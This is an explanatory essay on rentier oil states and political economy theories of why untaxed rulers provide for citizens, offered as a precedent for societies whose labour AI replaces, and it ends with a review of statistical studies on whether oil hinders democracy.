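# Resource-rent states as precedents for prosperity without bargaining power

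## What a resource-rent state is, and what bargaining power its citizens lack

A resource-rent state, which political scientists usually call a rentier state, gets most of its revenue from selling oil, gas or minerals abroad and little from taxing its own people. In Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, for example, governments have for decades given citizens public jobs, free schooling and health care, and cheap fuel, and have asked for very little money in return. Their history bears on whether people can be well off for long when those who pay for their welfare do not need them. AI has revived this question because systems that replace human labour could leave governments living on the profits of a few companies instead of taxes on wages. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might gradually lose their hold on institutions,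 both treat oil states as an existing example of what could follow.

### Rent, and the states that live on it

Rent is income above what it takes to bring a resource into production. If a barrel of oil costs $15 to find, pump and ship, including a normal return for investors, and sells for $70, the remaining $55 is rent. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, cites Adam Smith's point that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent results from them. An oil state's income therefore rises and falls with the world price, and most of its citizens can do nothing about it.

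The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, in a study of Iran. He applied it to countries that regularly receive substantial external rents, meaning payments from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Oil revenue was his main case, but he also counted Suez Canal tolls and the fees countries collected for pipelines crossing their territory.

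Hazem Beblawi, an economist who later became Egypt's prime minister, tightened the definition in a 1987 volume he edited with the Italian political economist Giacomo Luciani. He set four conditions. Rent must predominate in the economy, which is a matter of judgement because every economy contains some. It must come from abroad, and the government must be its main recipient. Only a small part of society can produce it, while the majority distribute or spend it. The Arab oil states of the time met all four conditions. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of their exports, and the industry employed no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force.

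Beblawi thought it crucial that the rent came from abroad. Domestic rent depends on somebody at home producing something, so a ruler who lives on it has to keep a productive class working. Rent from abroad can sustain a country with hardly any such class. Beblawi's condition that only a few people generate the rent excludes countries that live on foreign tourism. They also sell a gift of nature, but much of their population has to cook, drive and clean for the tourists.

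Luciani distinguished two kinds of state. A production state lives off its domestic economy, so it has to raise revenue from its people and has a reason to want them to prosper. An allocation state receives its income from outside, and its main task is deciding who gets it. Beblawi described such a state's budget as a spending programme with almost no taxes attached, and expected citizens who paid no taxes to demand much less say in politics. Luciani went further, writing that democracy "is not a problem for allocation states". *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition* (Okruhlik, 1999) quotes that line to dispute it. Luciani later objected to how others used the theory, saying he had never meant rent to be the only explanation of how oil countries work.

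Scholars still argue over how well the label fits. Iran, which Mahdavy studied, is now a marginal case. According to *A Cyclical Rentier State*, its oil revenue per head is far below that of any other Persian Gulf country and well below that of Libya or Venezuela. The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla has called the Gulf economies "post-rentier". A Belfer Center (2026) paper disagrees, arguing that the Middle East keeps finding new sources of rent and remains far from a productive economy.

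### The fiscal contract

The theory of the resource-rent state builds on an older theory about taxes. In a fiscal contract, people pay taxes and rulers concede services and a say in government. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the historical sociologist Charles Tilly explained how such a contract could arise without anyone signing or even intending it. Europe's rulers wanted to defeat their rivals, and they had to raise the money for war from the populations they controlled. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, Tilly argued, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which then constrained later rulers. Resistance was more effective when it had powerful allies. Because the gentry mobilised against Charles I, the English Revolution of 1640 affected institutions far more than any of the rebellions under the Tudors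 did.

The political scientist Margaret Levi's 1988 theory, which *A predatory democracy* applies to classical Athens, holds that rulers try to maximise revenue but are limited by their bargaining power relative to everyone else's and by the cost of making and enforcing deals. Collecting revenue by force is expensive, so a ruler may instead offer enough in return that most people pay without being forced. Levi called such payment "quasi-voluntary" because people choose to pay while knowing that evaders face punishment. As *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* summarises the theory, rulers who depend heavily on taxpayers provide more public goods and accept tighter limits on their power, while rulers whose subjects have little to bargain with provide few public goods, coerce more and are accountable to nobody.

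Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, turned the argument into an economic model that added the mobility of assets, with the rise of Western European parliaments in mind. A merchant can send silver to another port, unlike a farmer whose wealth is in land. If the ruler raises the merchant's tax and offers nothing in return, the silver leaves and the tax yields less than before. The ruler may do better to ask what policies the merchant wants and grant some of them. Owners of more mobile assets therefore get a better bargain. The result is less democratic than it first appears, because particular groups gain control over policy and people whose property cannot move gain less.

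A ruler who gets revenue from an oil field instead of from merchants does not face the pressure that produced concessions in these accounts. The field cannot be moved abroad, it has no policy preferences for the ruler to defer to, and the ruler usually owns it already.

If taxation was one route to representation, a state without taxes lacks that route but may have others, which is a weaker conclusion than writers on oil states sometimes draw. Taxation also did not always lead to representation. In Tilly's own account, Spain's armed forces came to play a large and autonomous part in national politics. Whether untaxed revenue makes governments less accountable has to be tested statistically, and the measured effects are smaller and more disputed than the slogan "no representation without taxation" suggests.

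### The levers citizens hold

Bargaining power, in what follows, means the ability to impose a cost on rulers who cut provision. Taxes are only one source of it.

| Lever | Cost to rulers when citizens use it | What large external rents do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding taxes | Lost revenue | Remove it almost entirely: there is little to withhold |
| Withholding labour | Lost output | Remove it for most people; workers in the oil fields and ports keep it |
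| Refusing to fight | A weaker army | Weaken it: rulers can buy arms, hire soldiers and trade oil for foreign protection |
| Voting | Loss of office | Leave it where elections already decide who governs |
| Leaving, with money or skills | A smaller tax base | Remove most of it: the rent stays when people go |
| Revolt | Disorder or overthrow | Leave it, while paying for both handouts and police |

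Tilly's comparison of old and new states provides the evidence on soldiering. European rulers built their armies through long struggles with their own populations and had to accept restraints along the way. Many states that became independent in the twentieth century got their armies from outside, often in exchange for commodities or an alliance. Their rulers made no such bargain with their own populations, and Tilly observed that the armies easily overshadowed every other organisation in the country.

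Labour and revolt can differ greatly as sources of bargaining power, as Saudi Arabia's Eastern Province shows. The Shi'a minority there worked in the oil industry, so in principle they supplied the one kind of labour the state could not do without, yet they had few schools and hospitals. According to Okruhlik, the oil money to develop the province came after riots in 1979 and 1980.

Okruhlik argues more broadly that rent does not prevent opposition. Opposition arose in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain despite the handouts, and partly because of them, as governments gave generously to some groups and withheld from others, and the money also gave people the means to organise. When oil income fell in the mid-1980s, the Saudi government halted or scaled back almost all construction and development projects but kept funding Islamic universities, hoping to strengthen its religious standing. The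 universities had computers, fax machines and libraries, and they became the nucleus of early opposition to the ruling family. "Money does not spend itself", Okruhlik writes, and the political effects of rent depend on who decides where it goes.

That is a good argument against treating citizens of oil states as powerless, but it is weaker evidence of how much they can obtain. The Saudi monarchy outlasted all the opposition she describes, and revolt is a poor way to press for specific improvements. A ruler who depends on taxes has to worry every year that even small grievances will reduce compliance. People riot rarely and at great risk, so a government that fears riots has reason to avoid shocking cuts but much less reason to keep a clinic properly staffed. The threat of revolt also doesn't explain why some rulers respond to it with generous welfare and others with neglect.

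### How much, and how safely

Provision is whatever the state gives its citizens, including public jobs, cash, subsidies, food, housing, schooling and health care. The security of provision is how likely it is to last when revenue, rulers or rulers' aims change. Generous provision today is poor evidence of security. Beblawi judged the public services of the Gulf states adequate and sometimes excellent, and in the same pages attributed them to the ruler's benevolence.

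Gray (2011), in *A Theory of “Late Rentierism” in the Arab States of the Gulf*, argued that the original rentier state theory had not kept up with changes in the region's political economy. *Rentier State Theory 50 years on* describes the late rentier state as one whose government courts foreign investors, pays more attention to society's basic needs and sets up weak legislatures and municipal councils, but leaves no opening for a challenge to the ruling elite. Its citizens may live very well and have better ways to tell the government what they want, but they have gained almost no new power to make it respond.

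Four tests separate secure provision from provision that is merely generous:

1. Does it survive a fall in revenue?
2. Does it survive a change in what the rulers want?
3. Does it survive a redrawing of who counts as a citizen?
4. Can a citizen who has a dispute with the state over it win?

The Saudi cuts of the 1980s show why a state's revenue and its rulers' aims should be considered separately. When revenue fell, workers on state projects went unpaid while the building of mosques continued, because the rulers protected what they most wanted at the time. Their aims can also change when money is not short. The Saudi state ordered embassies and bank headquarters to move to Riyadh from the Hejaz, the old commercial region in the west, and routed pilgrims past the traditional markets of Jeddah. Okruhlik reads this as an attempt to shift business towards the ruling family's home region.

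Resource-rent states need a test for citizenship because oil money makes it a financial asset. Beblawi reports that during Kuwait's stock-market boom, the government allotted every citizen shares in new companies. Citizens who did not want their allotment sold the right to it to others, using citizenship certificates as proof of entitlement. As citizenship becomes more valuable, a government saves more by recognising fewer citizens.

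In August 1995, the Saudi state reportedly confiscated large parcels of tribal land in the south. Residents objected that not even a head of state may take private land. Their recourse was a kind of sit-in during prayers at a mosque. By then, according to Okruhlik, Saudis had come to regard what the state gave them as a right of citizenship. A legal right would have given the landowners a court that could rule against the government and enforce its ruling.

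### Similar rents, different governments

Places with resource rents have very different political systems. The table sorts eight of them by rent per citizen, which is yearly resource income divided by the number of citizens. The measure excludes foreign residents because, in a country like Qatar, they far outnumber citizens and receive little of the money. The bands are approximate and describe an ordinary year: "very high" means tens of thousands of dollars, "high" roughly $5,000 to $20,000, "middle" a few thousand, and "low" about a thousand or less.

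| Place | Rent per citizen | Political rights |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Very high | Few: hereditary emir, no elected national legislature |
| Kuwait | Very high | Limited: hereditary emir, who suspended the elected parliament in 2024 |
| Norway | High | Full: parliamentary democracy |
| Saudi Arabia | High | Few: absolute monarchy |
| Oman | High | Few: hereditary sultan, elected council with little power |
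| Equatorial Guinea | High during its oil boom | Few: one president from 1979 into the 2020s |
| Alaska | Middle | Full: a state within the US democracy |
| Iran | Low | Few: clerics screen candidates for office |

Norway and Alaska are comparison cases, since neither is fully a resource-rent state. Drago and Laine put oil's share of government revenue at about 30 per cent in Norway, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians pay substantial taxes. Alaskans pay federal taxes and vote in both state and national elections. Norway had also been a stable democracy since 1905, decades before it found oil, and its citizens kept the vote afterwards.

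Among the autocracies, rent and provision for citizens both vary widely, and more rent does not reliably mean more provision. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines anywhere. The description fits Equatorial Guinea far better, although between 1995 and 2014 it collected about as much rent per inhabitant as Oman, slightly over $8,000 a year, and, like Oman, had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s.

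## Why rulers who do not need taxes provide for citizens

Sultan Qaboos of Oman and President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea both had oil money and did not have to please taxpayers, but only Qaboos used the money to expand public services quickly. Existing theories each explained one ruler's behavior but not the other's. Beblawi and other early writers on resource-rent states expected rulers to spread oil money widely to keep people quiet. Scholars who build mathematical models of such states mostly expected rulers to keep it for themselves, since a ruler who does not tax wages gains little from a healthy, educated workforce and may have reason to fear one. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, note that the writers who expected generosity never explained in detail why a ruler would choose it.

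Rulers who do not need taxes have at least five plausible motives for providing for citizens. They may fear a revolt, need to keep particular supporters, compete with relatives for power, feel a religious or fatherly duty, or care about their reputation abroad. Different events weaken each motive, so the future of a clinic depends on why the ruler funds it, even if the clinic would look the same under any of them.

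| Motive | Who should gain most | When spending should rise | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of revolt | Groups able to organise against the ruler | When unrest threatens | Stronger police, weaker opponents |
| Keeping a coalition | Officers, clerics, officials, allied tribes | When supporters might defect | Supporters becoming easy to replace |
| Rivalry within the ruling family | Princes and the followings they court | Around a succession | One branch winning |
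| Religious or paternal duty | The poor, religious causes | In times of hardship | A successor with other beliefs |
| Reputation abroad | Projects that foreigners see | Before foreign scrutiny | Foreigners losing interest |

### The price of quiet

A simple model shows how fear could determine what a ruler pays. The ruler receives rent R each year and has N citizens. If they revolt, they succeed with probability q and share the year's rent equally. If they fail, they get nothing. Either way, revolting costs each of them k in injuries, prison and lost earnings. On average, then, a revolt is worth q·R/N − k to each citizen, and people stay quiet if the ruler pays them at least that much:

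transfer per citizen = max(0, q·R/N − k)

The "max" means that the ruler pays nothing when the sum is negative.

Suppose the rent is $100 billion, there are 1 million citizens, and a revolt would cost each citizen $10,000 and have a 30 per cent chance of success. An equal share of the rent is $100,000, so a 30 per cent chance of getting it is worth $30,000. Subtracting the $10,000 cost leaves $20,000. The ruler transfers that amount to each citizen, paying out $20 billion and keeping $80 billion.

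If the ruler hires foreign soldiers who cut the chance of success to 0.05, the gamble is worth only $5,000, less than it costs, so the transfer falls to zero even though the country is as rich as before. The ruler would gain from hiring those soldiers for any amount less than $20 billion a year. Any other way of making force less dependent on citizens, including AI that replaced soldiers, would have the same effect in the model.

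| Case | Rent | Citizens | q | k | Transfer per citizen | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100bn | 1m | 0.3 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20bn |
| Hired force | $100bn | 1m | 0.05 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Rent halves | $50bn | 1m | 0.3 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5bn |
| More citizens | $100bn | 30m | 0.3 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| More citizens, with little to lose | $100bn | 30m | 0.3 | $500 | $500 | $15bn |

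When the rent halves, the transfer falls by three quarters, because the cost of revolt stays the same. If that cost is $10,000 and q is 0.3, the transfer reaches zero once there are 3 million citizens. With 30 million, an equal share of the rent is only about $3,300, so even certain victory would not repay the cost of revolt. A ruler of a populous country therefore has to pay only if people have very little to lose, and even then the payment per person is small.

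Since Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same rent per head, the difference between them in the model must come from q or k. Eibl and Hertog's explanation amounts to a difference in q. In the 1960s and 1970s, insurgent leaders in Oman's southern province of Dhofar wanted to overthrow the government, and Oman's rulers used welfare to draw popular support away from the insurgency. Eibl and Hertog expect this response only to organised movements that want to take over the central government. Such a movement competes for everyone's loyalty, so the ruler has reason to improve services across the country. Separatists want a state of their own, which better public services will not give them, and governments usually treat them as a military problem. Brief protests leave behind no organisation that could renew the threat.

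To test the idea, Eibl and Hertog compared oil states that faced such a movement with oil states that did not. Over the 15 years after the threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened states, and health care and education were less unequal. The results for primary schooling were mixed. Eibl and Hertog found no similar benefit in countries without oil, whose governments are less able to afford both soldiers and schools. This is good evidence that fear can lead rulers to keep providing for citizens after a crisis has passed, though 15 years is short compared with the life of an oil field.

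Oil can also lower q. According to *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020), a peaceful uprising needs large crowds, a divided elite, and soldiers and police who change sides. Rulers with oil can spend money to prevent all three, and research cited in the paper found that nonviolent campaigns fail more often as oil revenue rises. More rent therefore increases what an uprising could win but also helps the ruler defeat it, so the transfer could rise or fall overall.

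The model leaves out a good deal:

- **Organisation.** It treats citizens as a single person. In reality each of them would benefit from a successful revolt without joining it, so many stay at home.
- **Differences among citizens.** A ruler can pay the people who live near the oil fields or the palace and ignore the rest.
- **What payments do to the threat.** A public job or a food ration that officials can take away gives its holder more to lose. But payments can also help opponents to organise, as they did in Saudi Arabia. In a model by Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict while handing over a small share can trigger it.
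- **What follows a victory.** The rebels' leaders may keep the rent for themselves, which makes revolt less attractive from the start.
- **Time.** Citizens care about next year's transfer as well as this year's.

### Promises made under threat

People don't believe a promise if its maker will later have no reason to keep it. Economists call this a commitment problem. In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the origins of democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish the power people get from institutions, such as a vote, from the power they get from being able to use force or cause disorder. Citizens of a dictatorship have only the second kind, and they seldom have it for long, because large numbers of them have to organise at once and the army has to fail to stop them. When this happens, the elite will promise a great deal, but once the crowds go home, the citizens lose this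 power and the elite can stop paying.

Suppose, in the same example, that a successful revolt wins the rent permanently and that citizens value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. An equal share of $100,000 a year is then worth $1 million today, and a revolt with a 30 per cent chance of success is worth $290,000 after subtracting its $10,000 cost. If citizens could threaten revolt every year, the ruler could satisfy them with $29,000 each per year.

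Suppose instead that citizens can threaten revolt this year but, after that, only in about one year in ten, and that the ruler pays them nothing in the years when they can't. Even if the ruler handed over the entire rent this year and in every later year when they could revolt, citizens could expect only $190,000 each, so they would do better to revolt now. A guaranteed $29,000 a year would satisfy them and leave the ruler with most of the money, but a ruler who is free to stop paying cannot guarantee it.

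Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that this is why elites facing revolution sometimes give up power when giving up money would seem a smaller concession. Extending the vote lets people who want the payments to continue make later decisions. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that the purpose of his electoral reform was to make revolution unnecessary. Democracies can also collapse, but once parties and trade unions have formed, many people have a stake in democracy and will defend it.

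Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, attributes changes in the threat of rebellion to whether citizens can act together. In the earlier model by Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, the threat is greater in recessions, because people lose less income by rebelling when incomes are low. If that applies to oil states, a temporary fall in the oil price could increase the pressure on rulers just when they have less money to relieve it.

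Eibl and Hertog give a reason to expect some promises to last longer than the commitment problem implies. Cutting a welfare programme gives its users a shared grievance to organise around, so in the model's terms the cut itself raises q. Rulers who foresee this may leave the programme alone long after the original danger has passed. This protects the programme less when the police can contain the anger, and Gulf governments did make cuts after oil prices fell in 2014.

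### Supporters a ruler cannot lose

An unpopular ruler can often stay in power, but not without the people who enforce orders. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues built selectorate theory on this point in 2003. The selectorate is everyone a leader can draw support from, and the winning coalition is the part of it the leader needs to stay in office. A directly elected president needs about half the voters, while a king or a junta may need only some officers, relatives and clerics.

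The cheapest way for a ruler to reward a coalition depends on its size. A ruler can give members of a small coalition private goods, such as contracts, luxuries and well-paid posts. As the coalition grows, paying everyone privately becomes too expensive, and the ruler does better to provide public goods, which also benefit people outside the coalition. Members of a small coalition also have strong reasons to stay loyal when many others could replace them. A challenger may promise them more but could drop them after winning, so they accept less from the current ruler, who keeps the difference.

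Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* added revolution to the theory. A threatened ruler can expand public goods, so that people have less desire to revolt, or restrict "coordination goods", such as a free press and the right to assemble, so that people find it harder to organise. These restrictions damage the economy, which costs a ruler who depends on taxes much more revenue than one who depends on oil. Their *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* models this choice formally and also finds that it depends partly on where the government's money comes from.

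Their data on leaders' survival fit this account, though more clearly for untaxed revenue in general than for oil. Among leaders with small coalitions, extra non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of GDP is associated with about half the risk of losing office. For oil alone, the risk is about 20 per cent lower, and when they add foreign aid to the analysis, neither oil nor aid has a statistically significant effect. Leaders with large coalitions, who are mostly democrats, see no such reduction in risk.

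The data on non-tax revenue came from another political scientist, Kevin Morrison, who reached a more optimistic conclusion about welfare in 2009. Morrison subtracted tax revenue from government spending in 118 countries between 1973 and 2001 to measure how much governments spent from oil income, foreign aid, borrowing and other non-tax sources. More non-tax revenue was associated with fewer changes of regime in both dictatorships and democracies. In dictatorships, it was also associated with higher spending on health, education, welfare and housing. Morrison argues that each regime uses the money to satisfy whoever threatens it, so dictators spend it on poorer citizens and democracies use it to tax the rich less.

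This is weaker evidence about oil than it seems, because Morrison's measure is only loosely related to countries' dependence on oil exports. When he split the measure into parts, income from state-owned enterprises, including national oil companies, had no statistically significant link to social spending in dictatorships. The two accounts of what dictators do are also compatible. A government can open clinics and shut down newspapers in the same year, which would leave citizens healthier but less able to object if the clinics later closed.

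The political scientist Michael Herb looked for the Gulf monarchs' crucial supporters within their own families. In what he called a dynastic monarchy, the ruler's relatives run the most important ministries, usually including defence, interior and foreign affairs. Kuwait's ruling Al-Sabah family began the practice in 1938, when it replaced merchants in the bureaucracy with relatives. A prince who loses the contest for the throne can receive a ministry as compensation, and so keeps a stake in the system. Herb observed in 1999 that no Arab dynastic monarchy had ever fallen to revolution, whereas the oil-rich kings of Iran, Iraq and Libya had all been overthrown.

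If Herb is right, family unity protects these rulers more than welfare does, so ordinary citizens have less leverage than they would if welfare kept the rulers in power. Citizens may still benefit from rivalry within the ruling family. A prince who runs a ministry can hand out jobs and contracts, and he may want supporters outside the family, especially when a succession is near. Once the succession is settled, that reason to court the public largely disappears.

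Duty and reputation are harder to test as motives, because rulers claim good intentions whatever their reasons. In March 2011 the Saudi Ministry of Health's *Dr.Al Hawasi* (2011) described new royal spending as proof of the king's love for his people. That may have been sincere, but a benefit that depends on one ruler's conscience is not secure under the next. Concern for opinion abroad is easier to see. The Royal Embassy of Saudi Arabia's *King Abdullah Announces New Initiatives to Improve Welfare Services for Saudis* (2011) presented the same decrees in English, on an American press-release service, the day the king announced them. Danger from abroad can matter more than opinion there. Herb later argued that the risk of an Iraqi invasion made Kuwait's rulers more willing to share power with their citizens.

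### The spending of 2011

In early 2011, as protests spread from Tunisia and Egypt, several Gulf governments announced large new benefits. The timing and recipients of these benefits provide a rough test of the rulers' motives, although a single decree can have several motives.

Fear of unrest would explain the Saudi spending packages well. King Abdullah announced the first on 23 February, less than two weeks after Egypt's president fell from power, and a larger one on 18 March. *Riyadh spends to curb unrest*, an article in the Middle East business magazine MEED, put the total at $129 billion, but that figure probably includes some money twice. MEED's *Saudi Arabia outlaws criticism of religious establishment* put the March package at about 350 billion riyals ($93 billion), including about 135 billion riyals ($36 billion) that the king had already announced in February. Even the lower total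 is about $5,000 for each of the 18.5 million Saudi citizens.

Most of the benefits were for the general public. The king promised 500,000 homes, costing 250 billion riyals, and a monthly payment of 2,000 riyals for people looking for work. State employees received two months' extra salary and a higher minimum wage. In the transfer model, a population as large as Saudi Arabia's gets nothing unless people have little to lose, and many young Saudis had little to lose. Unemployment among those aged 20 to 24 had reached 39.3 per cent in 2009, up from 28.5 per cent in 2000. Joblessness had been rising for years before the Arab uprisings, so duty alone would not explain why the king acted when he did.

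The king also made any revolt less likely to succeed. The decrees created 60,000 law enforcement jobs at the Interior Ministry, which gave work to young men and strengthened the police. The National's *Saudi king unveils massive spending package* reported that Saudi Arabia sent 1,200 troops that week to support Bahrain's royal family.

Part of the package rewarded supporters. The Express Tribune's *Saudi king orders $100 billion in social benefits* reported that the king thanked the religious establishment for ruling that demonstrations were forbidden, and gave around a billion riyals to religious bodies. Gregory Gause, a Middle East scholar whom MEED interviewed, called the clerics the regime's most important coalition partner. But the money for religious bodies was less than a third of one per cent of the March package, while housing was more than 70 per cent. The king also favoured the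 clerics by banning criticism of the country's senior religious scholar. Homes take years to build, so the government would still have to deliver the largest item it had promised after the danger had passed.

The aid to Bahrain and Oman also fits the idea that governments provide for citizens out of fear, though some of the fear was felt by other governments. Both countries faced protests, and they were the poorest of the six monarchies in the Gulf Cooperation Council. Officials described the plan to the Associated Press (2011) as a Gulf version of the Marshall Plan, the American programme that rebuilt Europe after the Second World War. The final offer, according to Gulf News' *GCC pledges $20 billion in aid for Oman, Bahrain*, was $10 billion for each country's housing and infrastructure over ten years. The Washington Institute's *Gulf States Mull Massive Aid for Oman and Bahrain* gives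 a possible motive for the neighbours to pay. The Saudi royal family feared that new political rights in Bahrain would lead Saudi Arabia's own two million or so Shi'a, many of whom lived near the oil fields, to demand the same. Some of the money therefore depended on how worried foreign rulers were.

It is less clear whether Kuwait's emir was responding to unrest when he gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and free basic food until the end of March 2012. Gulf News' *Kuwait's parliament endorses $4 billion gift* shows that he ordered the gift the week before parliament approved it. The approval came one day after protests began in Egypt, and the broadcaster RFE/RL wondered whether the two were connected. The emir's order came too early to be a reaction to those protests, but he could have been reacting to Tunisia, whose president had fled in mid-January.

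Kuwait's emir gave citizens cash and free food, officially to mark 50 years of independence, 20 years since liberation from Iraq and five years of his reign. Rising prices may also explain the gift. Gulf News' *Kuwaiti ruler grants $4b, free food to citizens* reported that food prices had risen by 12.3 per cent, and members of Kuwait's elected parliament had voters to please. According to the same article, the gift excluded 2.4 million foreign residents, more than twice the number of citizens. Everyone who qualified received the same amount, which is a poor way to reward a small coalition. The gift also committed the government to little, since parliament specified in an explanatory note that the cash was a one-time payment.

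Of these states, Qatar is the hardest to explain by rulers' fear of unrest. In September 2011 the government raised basic pay and benefits by 60 per cent for civilian state employees, 120 per cent for military officers and 50 per cent for other ranks. David Roberts, a Gulf specialist then working in Doha, told Arab News (*Qatar raises state salaries, pensions*, 2011) that there was no mass of angry Qataris and that the government had not acted out of weakness. The salary increases alone cost 10 billion riyals ($2.7 billion) a year, and Arabian Business (*Qatar hikes salaries, pensions for state employees*) put the cost of the whole package at 30 billion riyals or more.

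Coalition and family politics offer a better explanation. Officers received by far the largest increase, and they are best placed to carry out a coup. Gulf States Newsletter's *Qatar’s pay and pension rises could store up problems for the future* (2011) described the decree as a grand gesture to unite Qataris behind the ruling Al-Thani family. The heir apparent, Sheikh Tamim, announced the decree and became emir less than two years later. In selectorate theory, a ruler with a small coalition is most vulnerable soon after taking power, so an heir has good reason to win support in the army and the civil service beforehand.

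## Whether untaxed revenue makes governments less accountable: the measured effects

Qatar's pay rises were one government's choice in one year, so they don't show whether governments that live without taxes are generally less accountable. Researchers have studied that question by comparing many governments. Some compare countries and mostly measure political rights, such as whether elections are free. Others compare towns within one country, where it is easier to follow money from its source to a classroom or a clinic. Researchers who compare countries have long disagreed about whether oil does any harm. The town studies agree more with one another, but a town with an elected mayor is very different from an oil monarchy.

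### Oil and political rights

The American political scientist Michael Ross began the statistical debate with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured oil dependence as fuel exports divided by GDP, and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. He tested whether countries that depended more on oil scored lower five years later than others with similar incomes, Muslim populations and earlier democracy scores.

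Oil exports equal to about 45 per cent of GDP, the 1995 level in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Metals and other minerals had a somewhat larger effect for the same share of GDP. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and yields little rent.

Ross also checked whether the Gulf monarchies alone had produced this result. When he allowed for the Arabian Peninsula being undemocratic for reasons other than oil, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant. In that estimate, location on the peninsula accounted for a difference of 3.7 points, far more than oil did.

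Ross's test of the fiscal contract gave it modest support. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. If that figure is taken at face value, most of the effect must come from something else, such as patronage or police. Ross also cites the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who argued that heavy taxation in the region had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

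One weakness of this study is that it measures oil exports as a share of GDP. If two countries each export $10 billion of oil a year, and one has a GDP of $20 billion while the other has a GDP of $200 billion, Ross's measure gives 50 per cent for the first and 5 per cent for the second. Herb (2017) argues in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse* that such measures capture poverty as much as rent. Ross's control for income solves only part of the problem, because bad government may itself cause dependence on oil. A civil war, for example, can close a country's factories and leave its oil wells as almost the only thing still earning money. According to NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), the economists Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte found that countries with abundant resources tended to have better institutions, and that conflict and poor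 institutions led to dependence on those resources.

A more basic difficulty is that oil states may differ from other states in ways that no dataset records. For example, oil did not cause a country's dictatorship if the country had been a dictatorship for centuries before anyone drilled there. Researchers can account for permanent differences by giving each country its own constant in the statistical model, so that only changes within the country count as evidence. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

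### Which comparison is fair

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made that footnote's problem the centre of the debate. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, assembled records going back as far as 1800 and followed countries over time. They looked first at 53 countries that relied on resources. In eight of them, democracy tended to be weaker when resource income was higher. In 19 it tended to be stronger, and in the other 26 they saw no clear pattern. They then analysed 163 countries together with a model that, in simplified form, looks like this:

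democracy = country constant + year constant + b × oil income + other factors

The country constant removes whatever never changes about a country, and the year constant removes whatever affected all countries at once, such as a world war. With both removed, b measures the effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo's estimate of b was positive, so if anything, more oil income went with more democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. One was that Haber and Menaldo had mostly compared each of the 53 countries with its own past. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 over a few decades, while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 30 to 60. The oil state has improved by 10 points but fallen 20 points further behind the others. Similarly, from about 1980, oil states became more democratic,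 but much less so than the rest of the world.

The other objection concerns dates. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per inhabitant before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until about 1970, moreover, a few foreign companies kept most of the rent from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new terms, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If oil protects dictators by giving them money, there is no reason to expect an effect before they had it. Andersen and Ross therefore let the effect differ between the two periods:

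democracy = country constant + year constant + b × oil income + c × (oil income after 1980) + other factors

The calculation allows oil to have one effect up to 1980 and a different effect afterwards. It was repeated with other cutoff dates in place of 1980. For cutoffs from 1982 to 1990, the effect after the cutoff was negative and statistically significant.

A simple count of countries that became democracies shows the same pattern. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil democratized at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil democratized more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per inhabitant as producers, non-producers democratized five times as often.

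This is a good answer to the claim that oil has never mattered, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In one version of the model, about $2,600 in extra yearly oil income per head lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984. The effect disappears if the break is set before 1976, which may be why Haber and Menaldo found no curse when they left out the years before 1973. Governments took control of their oil gradually, so a delay is plausible, but Andersen and Ross concede that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. They estimate that oil accounts for only about 4.5 per cent of the changes over time in the authoritarian producers' democracy scores.

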